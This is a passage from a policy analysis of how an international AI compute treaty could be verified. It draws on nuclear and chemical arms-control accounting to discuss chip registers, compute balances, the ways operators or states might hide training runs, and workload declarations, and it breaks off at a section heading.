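Responsibility for reporting is unclear when a company based in one state trains a model on rented chips in another. The draft makes each state responsible for runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction", which could describe the company in the first state and the data center in the second, so the run could be counted twice or not reported at all. The simplest solution is probably to make the state where the chips are located responsible for reporting the run, and to require the data center's operator to get the necessary information from its customer.

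Taiwan, where TSMC has its main factories, also raises a political question, because China does not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States. An AI agreement would need a similar arrangement, because Article VI would otherwise not cover the most important chip factories.

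### Domestic reporting rules

The United States briefly had the closest thing to a national compute declaration. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, as the first real example of a compute threshold. According to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a briefing by the law firm Fenwick, companies had to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired or owned a cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s, also had to report its location and total computing power. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

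The MIRI draft's cluster limit is about 6,000 times lower than the order's, and its reporting threshold for training is 10,000 times lower than the order's general figure. The draft's thresholds are lower largely because it is meant to make a secret training run impractical anywhere in the world, while the order was meant to inform one government about a few leading companies. Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose.

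California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. Neither law requires an inventory of chips, nor do the EU's rules, which have a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the United States joined a compute agreement tomorrow, no general law would require chip owners to give the government the information it needed to compile the first register.

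### How chemical declarations set their thresholds

The Chemical Weapons Convention faces a similar problem, because many of the chemicals used to make weapons also have civilian uses. It divides them into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons such as sarin and a few closely related chemicals. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for permitted purposes such as research and protection. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for medical or other research does not have to declare them. For the other two schedules, states must declare a site once its yearly quantity of a chemical passes a certain level, and routine inspections begin at a higher level.

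| Chemical | Example | Declare above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, incapacitating agent | BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | PFIB | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 figures cover what a site produces, processes or consumes. The Schedule 3 figures cover only production, and the 200 tonnes is the total for all Schedule 3 chemicals at the site.

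States report past activity once a year, within 90 days after the year ends, and also declare what they expect to make in the next year. The MIRI draft is more demanding because it requires quarterly updates, which is reasonable given how quickly a large cluster can finish a run.

An AI agreement could usefully copy this gap between what must be declared and what is inspected. The MIRI draft requires both registration and continuous monitoring for every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. At the speed assumed above, 130 H100s would need about 90 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Clusters of between 16 and 130 chips could therefore be registered but visited only once a quarter, since they could hardly complete a banned run between visits. Quarterly visits would again be a weak check on the separate post-training limit, which 130 chips would reach in nine days. Drafters would have to decide whether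 modified older models worry them enough to justify permanently monitoring so many small sites.

The convention also shows that definitions can take years to settle. Industrial products often contain a scheduled chemical at low concentration, and the members had to decide when such a mixture must be declared. They did not agree on concentration limits for the most toxic Schedule 2 chemicals until 2009, twelve years after the treaty took effect. AI hardware changes much faster than chemistry, and the MIRI draft leaves its precise definition of an AI chip to a later annex.

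### Mixed chips and scattered sites

American export controls have traditionally classified chips by their individual performance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that these controls assume buyers can be stopped from combining weaker chips to get the same capacity, but do not themselves provide a way to stop them. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by adding up the capacity of all the chips in a cluster, whatever their make. It counts hardware not designed for AI if its owner could effectively repurpose it.

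Adding up capacity can also cover companies that have never trained a model. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, counts as about a third of an H100 under the draft's formula, so an animation studio with 50 of them in one building could own a covered cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis and say further research is needed to determine whether these could produce violations. Excluding these cards from a treaty would spare studios and gamers, but it would also give anyone building an undeclared cluster a reason to buy them.

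The original definition had a more serious gap, because it measured only processing speed. It rested on the assumption that clusters below the limit could not usefully train large models together over ordinary internet connections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) points out that newer methods weaken that assumption. The draft already prohibited linking small clusters in this way, but an inspector who found one small site would have had trouble proving that it belonged to a larger operation.

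In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* therefore introduced a second limit. It covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. The change affects newer chips most. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so ten of them must now be registered, whereas the old rule allowed 16 without registration. MIRI estimates that evading the rules this way would now cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites. These figures are rough because they come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to sizes nobody has tried.

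### Reinforcement learning and inference

Under the draft, training includes reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model on its own better trial answers. The draft leaves open whether the FLOP used to produce those answers count towards the total.

Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^22 FLOP on adjusting an older model and 4 × 10^23 on producing the answers. The run is below the 10^23 limit on post-training if only the adjustments count, but nearly five times the limit if everything counts. Two honest states could therefore report the same run differently, and the verification body would see an anomaly caused only by their counting methods. MIRI acknowledges that the methods for counting FLOP still contain ambiguities. An agreement would also have to say whether several runs on the same model are counted together, as they are under California's law, since the draft's limits apply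 to a single "training run".

Developers can also make a model more capable without more training, by letting it work longer on each answer, and a training threshold does not capture this. Peter Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, thinks in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments might have to monitor inference if it made models dangerous. If this took a great deal of compute, however, it might be feasible only on large clusters that governments already monitored. His argument is a good reason to declare chips as well as training runs, because a chip stays on the register whether it is used for training or inference.

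### Military sites

Article V contains no exemption for armed forces or intelligence agencies. Their clusters would have to be registered like any others, though Article VII would allow less intrusive monitoring of sensitive sites, with fewer visits by foreign inspectors and more automatic equipment. Barnett doubts that states will accept this for military data centers. An exemption would be worse, since every other party would then have to assume that the military held the hidden chips.

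Arms control offers some encouraging precedents. Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that nearly all states told inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The two superpowers exchanged site coordinates under a classified agreement, so a declaration need not be public. But missile bases were hard to hide from satellites, and their weapons could be protected in silos or at sea. A modest military cluster is easy to conceal and easy to damage, so a defense ministry would see the register partly as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues even count it as an advantage of their plan that gathering chips in known places makes them easier to disable.

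### Thresholds that age

All of these limits will become less effective over time, but how fast is uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low estimate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^24 in about four years, and at the high estimate in a little over a year. If the cluster limit had to fall by a factor of three each year to give the same protection, it would drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one during the third year, when the register would have to include individual computers.

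The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research into better training methods. Barnett thinks that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions of this kind, and he expects them to be hard to verify. If the restrictions failed, the thresholds would have to be lowered. The head of the technical body could lower them immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China each have a veto on the Council, and either would have an obvious reason to use it if it had many clusters just below the old limit. Even an agreed reduction would need its own grace period, because thousands of owners who had never had to declare anything would suddenly be missing from the register.

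## Checking the accounts: how anomalies are found

A register of chips gives inspectors a starting figure, which they can test by checking whether the numbers still add up three months later. Nuclear inspectors have done this with uranium and plutonium for decades. Their method should work well for chips, which people can count one by one, but much less well for the computation the chips perform.

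### Material unaccounted for

The operator of a nuclear plant keeps a book inventory. It starts from the amount found at the last stocktaking, adds everything that has arrived since and subtracts everything that has left. At the next stocktaking, usually a year later, the operator measures what is actually there, and IAEA inspectors verify the result. This is the physical inventory. The difference between the two figures is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

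MUF = (opening inventory + receipts − removals) − closing inventory

A plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 2,000 and ships 1,900 should have 600 left. If it finds only 594, its MUF is 6 kilograms. A plant can also find more than it should have. CNIC's *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005*, by a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, describes a surplus of 0.6 kilograms at one plant.

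The IAEA expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to be zero where a plant handles countable items, and investigates any other result as a problem, such as a bookkeeping mistake. It expects some MUF where a plant handles powders and liquids, because no scale or chemical analysis is exact. Its standard allowance for this error is 0.2 percent at a uranium enrichment plant, 1 percent at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, and 25 percent in a separate waste store. Inspectors check whether the MUF is larger than measurement error would explain. They usually set the alarm threshold so that an honest plant has only a small chance, for example 1 percent, of exceeding it.

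At a large plant, a 1 percent error can hide enough plutonium for several bombs. The IAEA cannot rule out that a bomb could be made from 8 kilograms. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and 8 kilograms is about 0.1 percent of the plutonium that fuel would contain. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) describes a calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT, who found that with one stocktaking a year, inspectors could be 95 percent certain of detecting a loss only if it reached 246 kilograms, more than 30 times the IAEA's 8.

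Miller multiplied the throughput by the error and then by 3.29, which is twice 1.645. An alarm set 1.645 standard deviations above zero goes off 5 percent of the time when nothing is missing, and the true loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations higher for the alarm to catch it 95 percent of the time. The IAEA once used this formula for an official detection standard but later dropped it.

### Two gaps at Tokai

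Japan's nuclear complex at Tokai had two large discrepancies that took years to explain. One was at a plant that opened in 1988 and made reactor fuel from plutonium powder. Some of the powder stuck inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handled it. The operator worked with Los Alamos, an American laboratory, on an instrument to measure the powder in place, but its measurements were uncertain by about 15 percent.

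By 1994 the gap had grown to about 69 kilograms. Fifteen percent of that is 10 kilograms, so the instrument could not have ruled out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb, even if all of it was in the boxes. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, and the operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington campaign group, made the gap public in May 1994. Officials then admitted they had known about the problem since 1988, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). They had expected about 1.5 kilograms in each box, but three of the 17 boxes together held 43 kilograms. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the gap was below 10 kilograms, which could still have been enough for a bomb.

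The other gap was at the Tokai reprocessing plant, which had been extracting plutonium from spent fuel since 1977. In 1996 the IAEA and Japan agreed to take random samples of its liquid waste. Japan received the results in 1998, and they did not match what the operator had declared, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. In January 2003 Japan announced that the plant had extracted 6,890 kilograms of plutonium, 206 kilograms less than expected. The first official explanations, reported by Dawn, included unmeasured losses in waste water and errors in the original estimate. The expected amount had been calculated from how much plutonium forms in reactor fuel and had never been weighed.

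That April the government accounted for most of the shortfall. It attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 29 to radioactive decay and 12 to the metal tubes that had held the fuel, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The remaining 59 kilograms were about 0.8 percent of all the plutonium involved. That is within the IAEA's allowance for such a plant, but it is enough for about seven bombs. Lyman doubts that anyone could have derived such exact figures from waste so hard to measure. The IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material and expected the corrected figures to match its own independent data.

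Both gaps were probably innocent, but nobody could have established this from the accounts alone. The Japanese physicist Jinzaburo Takagi complained in 1994 that the world was attacking North Korea over smaller amounts, and asked why Japan could "get away with this". One answer is that Japan let inspectors in and eventually opened the boxes. But the first gap took eight years to close, and the second took five years to explain after the sampling results arrived. By comparison, a thousand H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

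Accounts can also reveal a real loss. In 2005 the accountants at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant noticed that less material was arriving than the records implied. Over eight months, about 190 kilograms of plutonium had leaked from a pipe into another part of the building. Several safety instruments that should have detected the leak were faulty.

### The balance for chips

The same sum works for chips:

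Chips unaccounted for = (opening count + receipts − transfers − certified destruction) − closing count

Take the state from the earlier example, which declared 200,000 H100-equivalents at four sites, and suppose that a private company's data center holds half of them. All its chips are H100s, and its figures for one quarter, which are invented, look like this:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening count, January 1 | 100,000 |
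| Received from suppliers | + 1,200 |
| Transferred to other declared sites | − 500 |
| Certified as destroyed | − 400 |
| The books should show | 100,300 |
| Closing count, March 31 | 100,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 300 |

A gap of 0.3 percent would be unremarkable in a plutonium plant, but chips can be counted individually, so the gap should be zero and the state should be able to list the 300 missing serial numbers. If somebody has moved those chips to a secret site, the chips would need a little over three months to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40 percent of peak speed. They would still be there the next quarter, so the gap would matter until somebody found them.

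Inspectors need to check that equipment is real as well as count it, because a cheater can fill a rack with fakes. US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer in March 2026 over servers that allegedly went to China. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that the accused allegedly used false documents and dummy equipment to get through audits. The IAEA has long listed dummy fuel assemblies as a way to conceal a theft. To detect fake chips, an inspector could make each selected unit run a short test and report its serial number electronically.

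Inspectors could test a random sample instead of all 100,000 chips. The IAEA's formula for the number of items to sample is n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the total, D is the number of fakes and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. For a 90 percent chance of finding at least one fake, inspectors would need to test 230 chips if there were 1,000 fakes, 765 if there were 300, and 2,277 if there were 100. These figures assume that the test always recognizes a fake.

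A company could also move real chips from one site to another in time for the next count, a tactic the IAEA calls borrowing. Nuclear inspectors counter it by visiting several plants at once. For chips, the verification body could compare serial numbers across all sites, if the counts were close together in time. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting AI data centers would cost at most about as much as the nuclear inspections that states already accept.

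### The balance for compute

A site whose chips are all present could still have used some of them for a forbidden run, so the verification body also needs to account for what they computed:

Compute unaccounted for = (chips × peak speed × time × utilization) − declared workloads

Utilization is the average fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. At the H100's exact rating of 989 trillion operations a second, 100,000 chips could perform at most about 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The hypothetical site had 100,000 chips at the start and end of the quarter, so this total is close enough to its capacity.

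Suppose the site's logs indicate an average utilization of 50 percent, which means the chips performed 3.845 × 10^26 FLOP. The company has declared training runs, inference and tests totaling 3.768 × 10^26 FLOP. The difference is 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, equal to 1 percent of the site's peak capacity and more than seven times the draft's 10^24 limit.

The gap could come from a secret run or an error in the utilization figure. If the real average was 49 percent, the gap disappears. Utilization is hard to measure because the standard reading on an Nvidia chip gives the share of time the chip is running something, which can be close to 100 percent while the chip performs far fewer operations per second than its peak. An average over 100,000 chips and 90 days could easily be wrong by one percentage point.

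Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a method called compute accounting, which avoids part of this problem by counting chip-hours. The operator logs what each chip was doing, the verifier checks the log, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The invented site has 216 million chip-hours in a quarter. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 700,000 of them, or 0.3 percent, at 40 percent of peak speed, and 280,000 if the chips could somehow run at full speed. The operator would therefore have to account for more than 99.7 percent of its chip-hours, including idle hours. Scher and Thiergart concede that most ways of classifying a chip's activity make this hard to demonstrate. The method also depends on whether the declared workloads are what the company claims, which inspectors have to check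 separately.

They also suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips, so that a group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. In their example, each group has 128 chips. One group of H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would take about seven and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP, so small gaps in its accounts would matter much less. The site would lose some flexibility, and inspectors would need to be sure that nobody had added a cable.

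### How exact the books must be

Applying Miller's formula to the invented site shows how hard the 10^24 FLOP limit would be to verify. If the compute balance has a standard error of 1 percent of peak capacity, the smallest hidden run that inspectors could expect to detect with 95 percent probability is about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 25 times the limit. To detect a run of 10^24 FLOP with the same probability, they would need a standard error of no more than about 0.04 percent. For the draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, they would need no more than about 0.004 percent.

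If the error is 1 percent and the alarm is set so that only 1 percent of honest sites trigger it, a site that hid one run of 10^24 FLOP would trigger it about 1.4 percent of the time. The check would be nearly useless for detecting runs of that size, but it could still detect someone who used a large part of the site for months.

Adding up several quarters doesn't help much. Random errors partly cancel while repeated cheating accumulates, which is why the IAEA also tracks cumulative MUF. But a site that hid 10^24 FLOP every quarter would have to do so for about 160 years before the total stood out reliably from a 1 percent error. Errors that always go in the same direction, such as those from a badly calibrated utilization reading, do not cancel at all.

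The permissible error also depends on a site's size. A site with 1,000 H100s could meet the same test with an error of about 4 percent, because its capacity is a hundred times smaller. The verification body should therefore put its best instruments in the largest data centers, where an ordinary rounding error can exceed the compute used in a forbidden run. These sites are also growing. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the invented site grew at that rate, its permissible error would fall from 0.04 to 0.016 percent within a year.

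It seems unlikely that anyone could measure a large site's operations this accurately soon. Chip counts can be exact, so an agreement could rely mainly on them and use the compute balance to catch large diversions. Smaller violations inside declared data centers would then have to be found another way, such as by checking individual workloads.

### False alarms, and cheating within the error

Even well-kept accounts would produce regular false alarms. If 200 sites report every quarter, the verification body has 800 balances a year to examine. A test that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest balances would produce about eight false alarms a year, with an 87 percent chance of at least one in any quarter. If the body tests the chip count and the compute balance separately, each with a 1 percent error rate, it would get about 16 a year. At the 5 percent rate that IAEA advisers recommended in the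 1970s, a single test would produce about 40.

Lyman argues that nuclear inspectors should accept more false alarms to miss fewer thefts, as passengers accept extra searches at airports. The argument has some force for AI, since a missed run could do great harm. But each alarm might mean sending foreign inspectors into a company's data center, and rival governments could take an unresolved alarm as a sign of cheating. The number of open cases also depends on how long each one lasts. With eight false alarms a year, the body would have about two open at any time if each took three months to settle. If each took eight years, as the glove-box case at Tokai did, it would have 64.

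A careful cheater would try not to trigger the alarm. The IAEA uses the term "diversion into MUF" for taking material without falsifying the records and relying on measurement error to hide the loss. The operator of the invented site could do the same by using 0.5 percent of its chip-hours for a secret run, if the books were known to be accurate only to within 1 percent.

Operators can also adjust the accounts with entries that nobody checks. Inspectors worry that a plant could write off stolen plutonium as waste, and a data center could report working chips as broken or busy chips as idle. If the invented site reported 5 percent of its chip-hours as idle, that would be 10.8 million chip-hours, enough for about 15 runs of 10^24 FLOP each with the chips running at 40 percent of peak speed. Certified destruction deals with chips reported as broken, but idle time needs its own evidence, such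 as power readings for each rack.

A company could also falsify the records themselves, for example by declaring a secret training run as inference. Its accounts would then balance, so an absence of anomalies is only weak evidence of compliance.

### Evidence from outside

To find undeclared sites, or receipts that never reached the books, the verification body has to compare the state's figures with someone else's.

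Comparing sales and customs records is the most direct check, because every legal import appears in at least two sets of records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs offices often treat goods in transit differently, so the mismatch does not prove smuggling, but it would justify asking both governments about it.

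Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips vary widely. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the number smuggled to China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90 percent confidence. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and inferred a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

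The gap between Epoch's high and low estimates is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or 13 data centers the size of the hypothetical one. A verification body could not accuse a state of hiding 660,000 chips based on a median estimate, but it could ask the state a specific question, such as what happened to a particular shipment named in an indictment.

Other evidence is better at finding places than at counting chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, discuss several sources and the ways in which a state could defeat them:

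| Evidence | What it could reveal | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Customs records | Imports beyond what declared sites need | Making chips at home, using older ones |
| Power use | A large load with no declared data center | Building the data center inside a power plant |
| Satellite images, including infrared | Cooling equipment and waste heat | Going underground, or releasing heat into a large body of water |
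| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and falsified records | Strict secrecy, very small teams |
| Financial records | Large purchases of AI hardware | Shell companies |

Power readings are less useful inside a declared site. The invented site's chips can draw 70 megawatts, and the 1,000 chips that could produce the compute gap would account for only 0.7 megawatts. The power needed for cooling probably varies by more than that between a mild day and a hot one. Wasil and colleagues accept that rough energy measurements may detect only large violations. Whistleblowers could know about small ones, and the paper cites the rewards that American securities regulators pay, which are 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. A government intent on cheating could still keep its staff away from inspectors, so the paper also suggests regular in-person interviews.

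Outside evidence also contains mistakes. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded a correction to its estimates of who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. A verification body that relied on the uncorrected figure might have searched for about a million H100-equivalents that did not exist.

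### Innocent causes

The 300 missing chips at the invented site could have failed. If 2 percent of its chips fail each year (an assumed rate), the site loses about 500 a quarter, and an eight-week backlog in reporting and certifying failures would explain the entire gap. If the broken chips are in a storeroom, inspectors can count them there. If the company sent them to the manufacturer for repair without giving notice, its shipping records should match the manufacturer's.

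The compute gap might come from test jobs that nobody logged, or from chips that waited for data longer than the software reported. It could also come from differences in units. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, analysts often convert chips into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speed at 8-bit precision. Some chips gain less speed from that format than others, so a state that used 16-bit figures could honestly report a different total.

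A declaration can omit material because no reporting category covers it. Japan left 640 kilograms of plutonium out of its declarations for 2011 and 2012, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *An error in Japan's civilian plutonium declarations* (2014). Workers had loaded it into a reactor as fresh fuel in March 2011, but the reactor never started. The fuel was no longer in storage but had not been used, so it fit none of the reporting categories. AI chips could be missed in a similar way if a company had installed them but not yet switched them on, or if they were in a customs warehouse on the day of the count.

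An older set of IAEA rules, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, requires a state to report without delay if it has good reason to believe that material is missing beyond the normal losses the agency has accepted for that plant. An AI agreement could set expected failure rates for each type of chip in the same way. But if the agreement ignored gaps of up to 0.3 percent, the owner of the invented site could remove 300 chips every quarter, or 1,200 a year. A better rule would give the state more time to explain a small gap but still require it to account for every serial number.

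## Declaring what the compute was used for

A state could account for every chip in its data centers and still break an AI compute agreement, because the same chips can train a banned model, run an old one or forecast the weather. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. The state would therefore have to declare what its chips did, and the verification body would need ways to check the declaration.

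### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The convention's three schedules of chemicals mainly determine what states must declare and which sites inspectors visit, and a chemical can be a weapon without appearing on any of them.

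Chlorine, for example, is used to disinfect drinking water, and the German army used it as a weapon at Ypres in 1915. No government would have accepted a ban on it, so the convention bans holding it for use as a poison. It is on none of the schedules, but using it as a weapon still counts as a chemical attack. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the convention, concluded in 2023 that the Syrian air force had carried out such an attack by dropping cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned people in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was not on the schedules either, and the members added Novichoks the following year.

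The test of type and quantity matters because intent is hard to prove. A waterworks can justify holding several tonnes of chlorine, but inspectors who find the same amount at a barracks with no water to treat can tell that it is unjustified, even if they find no order for an attack.

A similar rule for compute would compare a data center's hardware with its declared use. Suppose a company declares that its 10,000 H100s answer questions from a million users of an older chatbot. If the model has 100 billion parameters and needs about two operations per parameter to write each token, or word fragment, the chips could produce about 430 billion tokens a day at 10 percent of peak speed. If each user reads 10,000 tokens a day, the company needs only 10 billion, which about 230 chips could produce. The type of hardware can also conflict with the declared use. With the methods of 2025, training needs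 much faster connections between chips than inference does, according to Scher and colleagues, so a very fast network linking all 10,000 chips would be odd for a chatbot service.

The mismatch would justify a clarification request. The company might have a good explanation, such as an expected rise in demand, and its orders and forecasts would show whether that explanation was plausible.

The comparison with chemicals is weakest on timing. Turning chlorine into usable weapons takes people and equipment, but an operator can switch chips from a chatbot to a training run within minutes. A data center may match its declared purpose during an inspection but not a week later, so a compute agreement also needs a continuous record of use.

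### What a purpose declaration would contain

Article VII of the MIRI draft would require states to accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at every declared cluster, to ensure that nobody uses the chips for prohibited activities such as large-scale training. The Coalition Technical Body could use operators' declarations of their workloads and re-run declared workloads to confirm them. It could also use inspectors, cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and mechanisms in the chips.

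This duty to declare is weaker than it looks. The methods are optional, so the technical body could rely on cameras and power meters and never ask for a declaration. The state submits the chip register, but the operator would submit the workload declaration, so a government could blame a company for a false one. Drafters who want the state to bear the burden of proof should make the workload declaration mandatory and have the state submit it.

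The draft does not specify what the operator would declare. A workable form would list each job, its owner, its start and end, the chips it used, its FLOP, and its class, meaning training, inference or non-AI work. For an invented data center with 1,000 H100s, the form for one quarter might look like this:

| Job | Owner | Dates | Chips | FLOP | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running an older chatbot | Software company | Jan 1–Mar 31 | 800 | 6 × 10^23 | Inference |
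| Adapting a model to read medical scans | Hospital network | Jan 3–8 | 64 | 1.3 × 10^22 | Training |
| Simulating the weather | National weather service | Jan 1–Mar 31 | 100 | 3 × 10^21 | Non-AI |

The chatbot figure is based on chips reaching 10 percent of peak speed, and the hospital figure on 40 percent. The weather service uses 64-bit arithmetic, which is about 29 times slower on an H100 than the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. Its FLOP are not comparable with the others, so the form should also include the precision. The MIRI draft would let the technical body restrict the precision at which chips can run, partly to separate AI from other work.

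Operators already hold much of this information. Cloud companies record the type of chip, the chip-hours and the power draw for billing, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The owner of a workload is harder to establish, because a customer can divide work among several providers or rent through another company. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, sought to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, and an agreement would probably need a similar rule.

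A busy data center also runs thousands of small jobs, and listing each one would be tedious. The operator could group jobs that use fewer than 1,000 chip-hours. But 70 jobs close to that size on one model could together reach 10^23 FLOP, the draft's limit on post-training, so the form should include a running total for each model.

### Claims that somebody can check

Governments cannot verify a promise not to build dangerous AI, but they may be able to verify a narrower claim that follows from it. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, gives the example that certain compute is "only being used for inference and not training". Amodo hosts test hardware for this kind of research, so it has an interest in the idea, but the example is a good one because a measurement could prove the claim false.

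*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 24, 2026) also examines how governance goals can become concrete, checkable claims. It discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections and audits would presumably belong to the first, re-running to the second, and sensors in data centers to the third. Chinese and Western researchers wrote the paper together, so it is a useful sign of what specialists on the two sides can discuss. The paper notes that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing.

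A more detailed breakdown comes from Baker and colleagues. They divide the task into four sub-goals, which at the invented data center would mean checking that:

- the chatbot, hospital and weather jobs were what the operator declared
- the models, data and code in those jobs followed the rules
- no other large job ran on the site's chips
- the state had no undeclared clusters elsewhere

A cheater would choose whichever of the four routes was least likely to be detected, so the weakest check roughly determines how well the whole system works. A cheater could also split a violation between two routes, for example by doing half of a run under a false label and half on a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest setting a lower threshold for each check, perhaps half the overall limit.

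Their methods are meant for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. The MIRI draft's limit on training runs is much lower, so a method that works well enough for their purpose could still be too coarse for the draft.

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations Scientific Advisory Board, notes that rules in the EU, the United States and China already require developers to report on their systems, but that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. The main candidate methods for checking a declared purpose are re-running a sample of the work, identifying workloads from physical measurements, and comparing declared jobs with the site's capacity.

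### Re-running a sample

During training, a developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters. Inspectors could pick some intervals between checkpoints at random. For each, they would load the earlier checkpoint, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare the result with the later checkpoint. For inference, they would give recorded questions to the declared model and compare its answers with the recorded ones. Inspectors could also check the declared FLOP by counting the operations in one training interval and multiplying by the number of intervals.

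Repeating a whole run from the beginning would not work as well. According to *SciCheck* (2026), two runs that follow the same procedure from different random starting points produce different and equally valid parameters, so there is no single correct result to compare with. To verify that a developer trained a model as claimed, the paper proposes that the developer publish the data, design and settings beforehand, and that a separate AI model then judge whether the saved snapshots look like those of a genuine run.

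Starting from a saved checkpoint removes the largest source of difference, but small ones remain. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. Inspectors therefore have to allow some tolerance. If it is too narrow, they will accuse honest operators, and if it is too wide, a cheater can make changes unnoticed.

Checking a random sample of intervals can expose fakes with relatively little compute. If an operator faked 1 percent of the intervals in a run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one fake about 95 percent of the time. In a run of 10,000 intervals, checking that sample would take only 3 percent of the original compute. But if each honest interval had a 0.1 percent chance of falling outside the tolerance, the same check would flag 26 percent of honest runs. Rerunning the suspicious interval on different chips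 should resolve many of these cases.

These figures assume that a fake interval always fails the test. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to construct results that pass without doing the declared computation, and they list better tests as an open research problem. Every job faked this way would free chip-hours for something else.

Rival governments would also have to agree on whose computers do the re-running. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper (Cankaya, 2026), proposes that both sides provide computers they trust, repeat the work separately and compare the results. The design also uses network taps, devices that copy data passing between machines, to give inspectors a record of what ran. However, Baker and colleagues note that intercepting all traffic between AI chips would require redesigned hardware, and that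 encrypted traffic is useless to inspectors unless the operator shares the key.

### Recognizing training from power use

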